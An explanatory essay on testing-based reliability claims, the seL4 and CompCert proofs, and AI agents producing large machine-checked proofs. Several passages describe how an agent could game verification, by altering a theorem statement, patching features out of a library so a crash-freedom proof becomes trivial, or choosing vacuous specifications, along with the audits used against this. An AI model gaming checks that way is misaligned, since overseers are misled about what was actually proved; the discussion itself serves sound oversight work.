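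A neural network is as easy to copy as any other program, but it rarely comes with an executable specification. If a person has to judge each answer and needs ten seconds to do so, testing a claim of a 10^-6 failure probability takes about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. If that person wrongly rejects one good answer in a thousand, the test also produces 3,000 false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one.

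### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program that has run for t hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running another t hours without one.

The result comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose the engineer begins with no opinion about the failure rate r and treats all values as equally likely. A program with rate r survives t hours with probability e^(−rt). The chance that a program which has survived t hours will survive s more is therefore

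∫ e^(−r(t+s)) dr / ∫ e^(−rt) dr = t/(t + s),

where both integrals run over all positive values of r. If s equals t, the answer is one half.

After a year of failure-free running (8,760 hours), the chance of a failure on the next ten-hour flight is 10/8,770, or about 1 in 900. The requirement is 1 in a billion, so the remaining factor of a million has to come from what the engineers knew before the test began.

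The reactor test has the same limitation. After 4,602 failure-free tests, an engineer who began with no opinion can be 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. But the system has only an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000 emergencies without a failure. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating 99% confidence as near-certainty, because the remaining 1% covers every failure probability from 1 in 1,000 up to 1.

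The prior evidence might be a careful development process, a record of similar products, or a design with redundant parts. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini examined several such arguments and found that each reaches a limit as the requirement gets stricter. Combining the arguments supports stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. They saw three honest responses: society can use the system with limited confidence in it, not use it, or set a weaker requirement and openly accept the risk. Instead, some requirements have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system for a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of 10^-9 per demand, compared with 10^-7 for the Sizewell B plant twenty years earlier.

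### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation represents prior evidence as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure probabilities. A complete prior gives a probability for every range of values, however narrow, and no engineer has evidence that detailed. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and two colleagues introduced in 2011, needs only the one or two beliefs an assessor can defend. It then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with these beliefs.

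An example in Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, starts with an assessor who is 75% confident that a program's failure probability is no higher than 10^-5. She needs to show that it is below 10^-4. The worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 10^-5, since a better program would be more likely to pass the tests. It puts the other 25% just above 10^-4, where a program misses the target but has the best chance of passing anyway. After n clean tests, Bayes' theorem gives her a confidence of

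0.75 × (1 − 10^-5)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 10^-5)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 10^-4)^n].

Her probability that the program meets the target is 75% before the test, 88% after 10,000 clean tests, 95% after about 20,500 and 99% after about 39,000. The 3/p rule requires 30,000 tests to reach its 95%, so her prior belief saves about a third of the testing. Her 95% is also a real probability, unlike the rule's.

The caution can require many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If she treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, she needs 4,602 clean tests. If she instead keeps only the total probability which that assumption gives to each of three broad ranges of failure probability, she needs 46,861 in the worst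 case. The extra 42,000 tests replace an assumption she had no evidence for, about how the probability is spread within each range. Salako and Muhammad accept that claims of ultra-high reliability will still depend heavily on the prior.

### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Difficult inputs often come in runs, as when a self-driving car enters a patch of fog. The test inputs may all be easier than real ones, or the oracle may miss some kind of failure every time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a model in which the assessor can include such doubt. The model adds one quantity, the probability that a failure follows a failure. In the extreme case, all the tests have the same outcome,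 so a program with a failure probability just above 10^-4 has a 99.99% chance of passing all of them, however many there are.

Suppose the assessor in the example has a 1% doubt of this kind. In the worst prior, 1% moves from the 25% for bad programs to the extreme case. Her confidence first rises much as before, peaking at about 97.5% after 55,000 clean tests, but then falls to 34% after 500,000 and 0.3% after a million. Salako and Zhao prove that any doubt about positive correlation, however small, eventually has this effect unless the program may be perfect.

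Confidence falls because a faulty oracle explains a million clean results better than even the best program in the worst prior. That program has a failure probability of 10^-5 and would almost certainly fail at least once in a million tests. So the assessor has reason to look for a flaw in the test, for instance by feeding the oracle some answers she knows to be wrong. The fall also reflects how few beliefs she has committed to. If she could also defend a 10% chance that the failure probability is below 10^-8, her confidence after a million clean tests would be about 91%.

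Small doubts about whether tests are independent can matter long before a million tests. Salako and Zhao calculate the upper bound on failure probability that an assessor can claim with 99% confidence after 100,000 tests without a failure. The bound is 4.7 × 10^-5 if the tests are certainly independent, but a 0.35% doubt about their independence raises it to 0.1, which is useless for such a long test.

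The confidence does not collapse if the program may have no faults at all, which Rushby calls perfection. With a 75% prior chance of perfection and the same 1% doubt, confidence rises and levels off near 98.7%, because a perfect program passes any number of tests. This is another reason to value evidence of perfection. Salako and Zhao think that some reactor protection software is simple enough for an argument that it is perfect, but that self-driving software is not, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. It is hard to see how anyone could make that argument for a large neural network, because its designers cannot inspect its rules.

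A few failures can help the assessor. If a program fails once and then passes many tests, this shows that the outcomes are not all the same and that the oracle can detect at least one kind of failure. Her confidence can then approach certainty, though this takes many more tests. This reasoning suits learned systems better than the argument from perfection does, because they usually fail occasionally in a long test.

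### The case for moderate claims

Littlewood and Strigini are often cited for the view that testing cannot support claims beyond 10^-4 or 10^-5, but they deny having set any such limit. How far testing can go depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence. For many systems, a figure of 10^-3 or 10^-4 is both measurable and useful.

Ashmore gives an example in which estimating software's failure probability to within a factor of ten is enough to correct a spending decision. A safety function fails if component C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure probability of 10^-5, and the backup has 10^-2. Analysts often enter an absurdly low number for the software, such as 10^-31, because they have no real figure. C then appears to be the weak point, and the engineers spend their money on it. But if the evidence supports only 10^-2 for the software,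 the software and its backup fail together with a probability of 10^-4, assuming independence, which is ten times C's failure probability.

Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect oppose all such numbers for design faults. These practitioners think that demanding the numbers wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. Others argue that the aviation authorities were right to certify software by its development process, since nobody can demonstrate 10^-9. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the two camps disagree about which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a question about probabilities. They count it as a benefit of the method if the calculation shows little ground for confidence in a system. This seems right, because leaving out the number does not reduce the uncertainty.

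The objectors have a point about self-deception. Ladkin and Littlewood report hearing from assessors that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and claim a safety integrity level (SIL). In their example, a client has 10^8 failure-free hours for an operating system, three times what the 3/p rule requires for SIL 3. Those hours prove little, because an operating system's full input history almost never repeats. The method works much better for a protection function that starts from the same state each time, reacts to a short series of sensor readings, and then resets.

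By this standard, a neural network that classifies one image at a time and keeps nothing from the previous one is a better candidate for statistical testing than an operating system. Ladkin and Littlewood's other conditions are harder for it to meet. Future images must have the same distribution as the test images, and somebody must notice every wrong answer.

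## How seL4 and CompCert were proved correct

A proof covers every input, so it doesn't require an operational profile or three billion tests. The two best-known programs with such proofs are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a *compiler*, which translates C source code into instructions a processor can run.

### A kernel small enough to prove

The *kernel* of an operating system is the part with full control of the hardware. The processor stops ordinary programs from touching each other's memory, but nothing restrains the kernel, so a single fault in it can do unlimited damage. The Linux kernel includes device drivers, file systems and network code. A *microkernel* leaves these to ordinary programs and keeps only the functions that need full control. Heiser puts seL4, a microkernel, at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for mainstream systems.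 seL4 runs programs side by side, gives each its own memory, passes messages between them and checks their permissions. It has no file system and almost no drivers.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein, Heiser and eleven colleagues published a proof that seL4's C code meets its specification. They used Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a human-written proof. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The table shows how each treats *scheduling*, the choice of which program runs next.

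| Description | Rule for choosing the next program | Size in lines |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any program that is ready, or idle | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | Search the queues from highest to lowest priority and take the first program that is ready; idle only if there is none | 13,000 |
| C code | The same search, using pointers and linked lists | 8,700 |

The team wrote the middle description as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and used a tool to translate it for Isabelle. They then rewrote the kernel in C by hand, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs depend on a large support system that would be hard to verify.

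### Refinement

A lower-level description *refines* a higher-level one if the higher one allows every behavior of the lower one. When the specification permits several results, the C code may always produce the same one, but it may not produce a result the specification doesn't permit. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

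A kernel can run forever, so the team compared single steps rather than whole executions. In a simplified example, the abstract specification stores the waiting programs as a set, {3, 5, 8}, and the C code stores them as a linked list, 5 → 3 → 8. Let R be the relation "the list and the set have the same members". The C code removes the first program, 5, which leaves 3 → 8. The abstract specification allows any member to be removed, so it can also remove 5, which leaves {3, 8}, and R still holds.

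In general, the proof must show that if R(s, σ) holds and the C code can go from state s to s′, then the abstract specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. So if the two descriptions start in related states, they are still related after any number of steps. Logicians call this proof method *forward simulation*.

The step in the example works only if the list is intact. Each entry in seL4's real lists also points back to the one before it, and a wrong pointer could make the kernel lose track of a program. The team therefore had to prove that all these pointers match before and after every kernel operation. A statement that always holds at those points is called an *invariant*. The proof had to cover the entire kernel, because any code that writes to memory might damage the list. The team proved over 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first of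 the two refinement steps.

The proof treats an ordinary program as able to change any memory it can access and call the kernel with any arguments, so the result holds for malicious programs as well as buggy ones. If the proof's assumptions are true, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow its buffers.

Refinement guarantees only what the higher-level specification requires. Taken alone, the abstract rule for scheduling would permit a kernel that idles forever. The executable specification rules this out, but it is longer than the C code. Researchers have since checked the abstract specification by proving that it has properties people want. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) describes two: *integrity*, which means that no program can modify data unless the access policy permits it, and *confidentiality*, which means that no program can learn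 data without permission. Both theorems carry over to the C code. Heiser accepts that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal.

The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code. Student projects and a port to another processor had already exposed 16 before the second refinement step began in earnest. The combined total is about 18 defects per thousand lines, far above the rule of thumb of 1 to 3, though this code was new and had seen little use. Heiser's team found that most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification or updates that hadn't been made everywhere. For instance, the code in one place checked for 0 to find out whether an interrupt was waiting, but the hardware signals "none" with 255. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

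The seL4 proof took 11 person-years. The often-quoted figure of 20 includes nine spent on tools and libraries that later projects can reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and covered about 8,500 lines of C. By one industry rule of thumb, a conventional high-grade security certification would have cost $87 million and proved much less. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reported 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. The total is now well over a million, as researchers have added security theorems, more types of processor and new features.

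### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof covered seL4's C code but assumed that GCC, a compiler far larger than seL4, translated it correctly. This was a real gap, since a study of 11 C compilers found 325 previously unknown defects. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, by Sewell, Myreen and Klein, closed the gap without proving anything about GCC. In *translation validation*, a separate tool checks the compiler's output every time, so the compiler itself doesn't have to be correct.

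The tool converts the C code, exactly as the earlier proof interpreted it, into a graph of simple operations such as 32-bit additions and memory reads. A decompiler uses a mathematical model of the Arm processor to work out the effect of the 11,736 machine instructions that GCC produced, and this becomes a second graph. Automatic provers then search for an input on which the two graphs differ. If they show that none exists, the machine code refines the C code, so everything proved about the C code is also true of the machine code.

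The machine code GCC produces for this particular program now only has to match the program's meaning as defined in the proof, whether or not GCC follows the official C standard. Sewell and colleagues had tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, but CompCert's proof and seL4's use different formal definitions of C in different proof assistants, and the two definitions might differ somewhere. Their own method covered all of the previously verified code only at a lower optimization level, which made system calls 15–20% slower. If the provers cannot settle a case, the developers get no guarantee, even if the machine code is correct.

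### What the seL4 guarantee assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The table combines them with the gaps Heiser reports and with later announcements.

| Outside the proof | What could go wrong | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A faulty chip or a cosmic ray changes memory | Assumption |
| Assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm | Errors on entering or leaving the kernel | Assumption, backed by manual review |
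| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | The kernel starts in a bad state | Assumption, backed by manual review |
| Management of caches and address translation | The kernel reads stale data or crashes | Assumption, backed by manual review |
| Devices that write to memory directly | A device overwrites the kernel | Assumption that they are absent or behave |
| Timing channels | One program infers another's secrets from delays | Research in progress |
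| Multicore | Two processor cores interfere with each other | Proof in progress |
| Time budgets for programs of mixed importance | A minor task delays a critical one | Kernel code proved correct on 64-bit RISC-V processors, in progress on Arm |

The list also depends on the logic being consistent and the proof assistant being correct. The Foundation considers errors in either much less likely than errors in the table.

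These assumptions sometimes fail. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical crash that affected some verified configurations on 32-bit Arm, in cache operations that the proof assumes are correct. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, and Anthropic reported some of the problems. The same page announces that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm is complete, but this proof doesn't cover timing. Sison (2026) explains that earlier tests found some timing channels that couldn't be closed on either x86 or Arm, because the processors have no instruction to clear certain internal state.

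People rely on seL4 within these limits. Heiser lists uses in national security systems, an aircraft communication system and NIO's mass-produced electric cars. Boeing engineers have also used it to isolate untrusted software on an autonomous helicopter.

### CompCert's theorem

A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one, and a programmer who rereads the source code will find no mistake. CompCert's theorem rules this out for the part of the compiler it covers. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states it in this form:

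for all S, C and B, if Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B and B ∉ Wrong, then C ⇓ B.

S is the source program and C is the compiled one. S ⇓ B means S runs with behavior B, which records the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops. Wrong is the set of behaviors in which a program does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. In words, if the compiler produces code and the source program does nothing undefined, the compiled program behaves as the source does.

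Real C leaves some choices to the compiler. In f() + g(), for example, the compiler can choose which function is called first. A more general theorem is therefore that if S never goes wrong, then C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B, so the compiled program does only what its source allows. This is refinement again, with the source program as the specification. Leroy's formal version of C fixes all such choices, so each program has only one behavior in a given environment and the two statements are equivalent. He proved the first because the proof can follow the source program's execution step by step.

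A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people need. The theorem also doesn't cover a source program that goes wrong, such as FFmpeg writing outside its memory. Ordinary mistakes in the source also survive compilation, so CompCert would translate the function that returns 0 for 65,535 into machine code that does the same.

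### One proof for each pass

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, each with an exact mathematical definition. Leroy proved a simulation for each pass, much like the one between a list and a set. Correctness carries from one pass to the next, so the 14 theorems combine into one about the whole translation.

*Register allocation* is a good example. Up to this pass, a program can use as many temporary variables as it likes. The processor has only a few registers (its fastest storage slots), so variables have to share them. Consider these four lines:

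```
a = x + 1
b = a * 2
c = b - 3
return c
```

A single register can hold a, b and c in turn, because the program has finished with a by the time it stores b, and with b by the time it stores c. The proof needs a relation between the states of the program before and after this pass. Leroy's relation requires a variable to have the same value as its register only while the variable is *live*, meaning that the program may still read its current value. Requiring this of every variable would fail after the second line, when the register contains b and the old value of a is gone. The rest of the proof shows that each kind of instruction preserves the relation.

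Deciding which variables should share a register is a hard search problem, and the best methods are difficult to prove correct. Leroy left the search to an unproved program and instead proved the correctness of a small checker, which confirms, among other things, that no two variables in use at the same time share a register. If the check fails, compilation stops, so a fault in the search program can't produce wrong code.

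CompCert and its proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. About 14% of the lines are the compiler's own algorithms, 10% define the languages, and 76% are the proof. In a small set of benchmarks, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC's standard optimizations, and more than twice as fast as those GCC compiled without optimization.

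Users still had to trust the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, the parser that reads the source text, the assembler and linker, and Coq itself. They also had to trust the tools that turned the proved algorithms into a running program. The parser was a weak point, since compiler testers found five defects in CompCert's unproved front end and none in its code generation. Leroy targeted a processor common in avionics, and CompCert has since become a commercial product.

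### Why these two proofs succeeded

Both programs are small. CompCert's algorithms take up about 6,000 lines, less than the C code of seL4.

seL4 and CompCert have precise, stable specifications. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) describes compilers as complicated programs with a simple specification, and the C language and the processor's instruction set change slowly. When seL4's specification did change, Heiser's team found that the effort needed to verify the new version varied widely. One new system call took a day to write and less than a week to verify, because it only bundled existing calls. Adding a single-use permission to reply to a message changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

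The programmers also wrote their code so that they could prove it correct. In seL4 they avoided several ordinary features of C, such as `goto` and pointers to local variables. The kernel ignores interrupts except at a few chosen points, so the proof doesn't have to cover an interruption after every instruction. Leroy wrote CompCert in Coq's own language so that he could reason about the code directly, and he added intermediate languages to make the individual proofs easier. These restrictions did not slow down the seL4 programmers, who designed and wrote the kernel in 2.2 person-years, while another group had needed about six for a comparable one.

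### Cost and the size of the specification

*Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 15,018 proved statements from seL4 and two other large projects and found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. Effort is roughly proportional to proof length, so a specification twice as large should take about four times the work. This is probably because each new piece of a system can interfere with every existing piece, and the proof has to rule out each case, which is also why invariants took so much work.

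The finding concerns individual statements, and there is little evidence for whole systems. Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) gives specification and proof sizes for six verified systems. Scaled down from seL4, the square rule predicts about 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, which has 24,000, and about 13,000 for CertiKOS, which has 95,000. Heiser warns against reading too much into so few data points.

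If the rule is even roughly right, dividing a system into modules saves a great deal of effort. Suppose a kernel has a specification of 4,900 lines and takes 11 person-years to verify in one piece. If its designers can split it into five independent modules of 980 lines, each takes 1/25 of the effort, or 0.44 person-years, and all five take 2.2. Real modules need descriptions of how they interact. If these make each specification 50% longer, the total rises to about five person-years, still less than half the original effort, plus the work of proving that the modules fit together.

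The same arithmetic shows why nobody has verified Linux, which has about 4,700 times as much code as the verified part of seL4. If its specification were also 4,700 times as large, a single proof of the whole system would take 4,700² × 11, or about 240 million person-years. If Linux could be split perfectly into modules the size of seL4, the proofs would take about 52,000 person-years.

CompCert is divided this way into passes, each of which takes only 1,500 to 3,000 lines to specify and prove. Heiser doubts that anyone could split seL4, because almost everything in a microkernel depends on everything else. The programs that run on top of it are easier to separate, since the kernel isolates them from each other. His group is now verifying LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 from components that mostly have fewer than 500 lines, and expects to finish in 2027.

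AI is also making proofs faster to write. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher describes an AI agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof in about four days, when a comparable one had taken several months by hand. But this only helps people who have a specification to prove their code against.

### The same conditions for a large neural network

The code that runs a neural network is short, and its job of applying given weights to an input is easy to specify. Engineers could prove that the code does this, and that its compiled form does too. The proof would rule out arithmetic mistakes and memory faults. It would not show that any answer is right, just as CompCert's theorem does not show that the source program is any good. If the weights cause a network to classify a mailbox as a pedestrian, the verified code will still output that wrong answer.

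A proof about a large language model's answers has to treat its billions of weights as part of the program. Size alone does not necessarily rule out a proof, because the square rule concerns the specification, which can be short even for a large network. "A higher income never lowers the score" is one line, and the proof is nearly as short for the credit-scoring network with no negative weights, because its designers built it to have that property. Ordinary training produces no such structure, and nobody can give the prover a list of invariants that explain why the weights work. The seL4 team could ask the programmers why a piece of code was safe, and change the code if the answer was too complicated.

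The abstract specification of seL4 defines the result of every system call. Nobody has an equivalent for most of what people want from a language model, so there is no specification against which to prove the network correct. Networks with narrower tasks can have precise specifications for at least some of their properties.

Heiser's team found that re-verifying a small, local change to seL4 always took little effort. Retraining a neural network, however, can adjust nearly all its weights at once, so every part of an earlier proof would need to be checked before it could be reused. Networks are also hard to divide into modules. In an ordinary network, each layer takes its input from the entire previous layer, and no one has written a specification for what any single layer should do. In this respect a network resembles the tightly connected seL4 more than it resembles CompCert's passes, but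 it is vastly larger.

The checkers in these two projects carry over to AI much better than the proofs. CompCert's theorem does not depend on how the search program finds its register assignment, so it would still hold if a neural network did the search. Translation validation would work equally well if a language model had written seL4's machine code, provided the tool could complete the comparison. Both projects have a precise definition of a correct answer, and checking an answer is easier than finding one.

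## Proofs written by AI agents

Writing the proofs took more work than any other part of verifying seL4 and CompCert, and AI agents can now do most of it. An agent here is a language model that can run programs, read the results and try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described early attempts in which Claude could finish many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. By autumn 2026, agents were producing proofs millions of lines long in a few weeks.

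### The agent and the checker

People first choose the statement to prove, and the agent writes a proof. The checker, a small program inside the proof assistant, verifies every step. If a step fails, the agent gets an error message and tries again.

Here is a statement about the C function that returns the next whole number, written for the proof assistant Lean:

```
theorem next_correct (n : UInt16) (h : n.toNat < 65535) :
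    (n + 1).toNat = n.toNat + 1
```

In words, for every sixteen-bit number n below 65,535, adding 1 gives the next whole number. Without the condition h, the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. An agent that started from the false version could get a proof past the checker by adding the condition, giving the result 32 binary digits, or redefining the right answer for 65,535 as 0. Each change leads to a valid proof of a different theorem. So people have to read the statement and make sure the agent can't change it unnoticed, but they don't have to read the proof.

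In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected that having AI models write proofs and a checker verify them would bring formal verification into the mainstream, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model invents. An agent that is right once in twenty attempts needs more tries than a better agent, but the proof that passes is just as valid.

This works only because a sound checker never accepts a wrong proof. Suppose a weaker checker, such as a set of tests, accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, and the agent is right once in 10,000 attempts. About ten out of every eleven accepted answers would then be wrong.

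The method works well for mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. A separate tool confirmed that the statement they proved matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The method also works for hardware. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of a proof about a processor design, and the researchers reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions by hand.

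### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the same loop to ordinary software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and are written in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

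Nobody had to write 123 specifications. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so each already had a *fuzz harness*, a short program that passes random data to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 such harnesses into theorems:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory wrongly or does something else undefined.
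2. A tool combines the machine code with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched program.

According to the resulting theorem, the program exits normally, with no memory error or failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 MB, every memory layout and every operating system response that the model allows. The theorem therefore covers even rare files like the one that triggers FFmpeg's fault, provided they are under the size limit.

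The patches give an agent a way to cheat, since a library with its features removed will never crash. The checker can't catch this, because a proof about such a library is still valid. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way. Some appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

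The guarantee depends on the models of RISC-V and Linux, which cover only single-threaded programs whose code is all in one file. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. The bug fixes also apply there, but the proofs don't, because they are about particular RISC-V instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder x86 is to verify. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to analyze. The team proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program, but the theorem assumes one specific model of processor and allows the program to crash during startup.

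Proofs on this scale use a lot of computing, and Lim and colleagues list token use as something still to be reduced. (A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.) The Fermat proof took about six billion output tokens, or about 460 per line. At that rate, a typical 600,000-line proof in the Anthropic and Theorem project would take roughly 280 million.

### What the harness leaves out

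A fuzz harness usually calls a library in one fixed way, so a proof about the harness covers only that way. Lim and colleagues constructed a small example in which a library lets programs read a file in pieces, and its harness opens a file, reads once and closes it. The harness never crashes, and an agent could prove that. But a program that opens a 64-byte file and reads 40 bytes twice will read 16 bytes past the end, because the library compares the second request with the size of the whole file instead of the 24 bytes that remain.

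Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with published proofs. On average, the harness used only 22.1% of the functions that the library offers to other programs. It used 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. These percentages somewhat understate what the proofs cover, because a single call to a parsing function can run a large part of the library. Parsing functions are also usually the ones that receive an attacker's file. Still, someone who hears that cJSON "is verified" will probably assume that the proof covers more of the library than it does.

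Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats its input as a list of commands such as open, read and close. It carries out any sequence that the library's rules permit, so a proof about it would hold for every program that uses those functions properly. With the help of AI agents, they built harnesses that use 89.3% of the functions on average, and found new bugs by testing alone. They have not proved that the harnesses never crash. Such a proof would need invariants, as the seL4 proof did, because the commands can come in any order and number. In the file example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the file.

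### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind verified a stronger property of a much smaller piece of software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how agents from a system called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions.

*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's account of the four-week project. Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Proving that the app doesn't crash would not have been enough, because an app that sends messages unencrypted may never crash. AI agents then wrote the proofs and audited them, marking 1% of the lines for people to check.

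The agents found no new vulnerabilities. But when the researchers gave them older versions of Signal with known flaws, the agents identified the flaws and could not complete the proof. This is good evidence that the specifications are not trivial, since the old versions would have satisfied a specification that was too weak.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof is about 6.5 million lines of Lean and covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the app or the phone's operating system, so it doesn't protect against spyware that reads messages off the screen.

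### Comparison with hand-made proofs

| Proof | What it establishes | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | The C code does only what the kernel's specification allows | 200,000 |
| CompCert | Compiled programs behave as their source code does | about 32,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 fuzz harnesses never crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million |
| AlphaProof Code | A test program for one-to-one Signal messages has selected security properties | about 6.5 million |

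The seL4 team wrote about 18,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, the Signal proof would have taken some 360 person-years and the 123 libraries about 10,000. These numbers exaggerate the gain, because agents write long proofs. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof has 17 lines for each instruction in the compiled kernel, and it establishes far more. (It is a proof about the C code, though, not the machine code.)

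Freedom from crashes is a much weaker property than correctness. A decompression library that turned every file into an empty one could satisfy the theorem. Some harnesses check more, for example by compressing a file, decompressing it and crashing if the result differs from the original.

Agents can also prove full correctness where a precise standard exists. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents did most of the work of proving that cryptographic code computes exactly what the published standards define. People still had to review the formal version of each standard. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel agents moved CompCert from Coq to Lean in six weeks. The original took about three person-years, but Leroy also had to work out the definitions and the structure of the proof, which the agents could copy.

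### Saying what was proved

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system. An agent that chooses its own specification may choose one that requires almost nothing. For instance, a program meant to find the largest number in a list could always return 0 and still meet the specification "the result is not negative".

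Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this sort of gap occurs. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using prompts from an earlier study. On one benchmark the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no requirement at all about their results. For those, the verifier had confirmed little more than that the program would finish and do nothing undefined. This was partly because the worked example in the prompts had no such requirement either. The researchers' own system requires a link to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests.

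In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes that people stop calling any program "formally verified" and instead name the properties that someone has verified. The label did little harm when proofs took years. People could assume that the seL4 team had not proved something trivial, because its reputation depended on the result and other researchers examined it closely. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, to far more than reviewers can examine.

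Keles also observes that a bug report is easy for a person to check, because it contains an input that makes the program fail. A proof is harder to check, because an error in any of the definitions behind it can undermine the whole claim. Verifying machine code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base but adds models of the processor and of Linux, which someone must also validate.

His rule seems right and is easy to follow. "Claude verified cJSON" is misleading, but users can learn what to rely on from one sentence, such as "Claude proved that this test of cJSON never crashes on inputs under 64 MB."

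### Guarantees about the output

None of these theorems is about Claude's weights. The proof about libexpat would be just as valid if a person had written it, and it isn't evidence that Claude is honest or that its next proof will be correct. Developers can therefore use a model to get a very strong guarantee about a piece of code, even though they can guarantee almost nothing about the model itself.

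They can do so only when a checker can decide whether the result is good, and for many tasks it can check only part of what makes the result good.

| Task | What a checker can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Every step of the proof | That the statement is the one people meant |
| Write code to a specification | The code meets it for every input | That the specification is complete |
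| Schedule exams | No student has two at once | That students will like the timetable |
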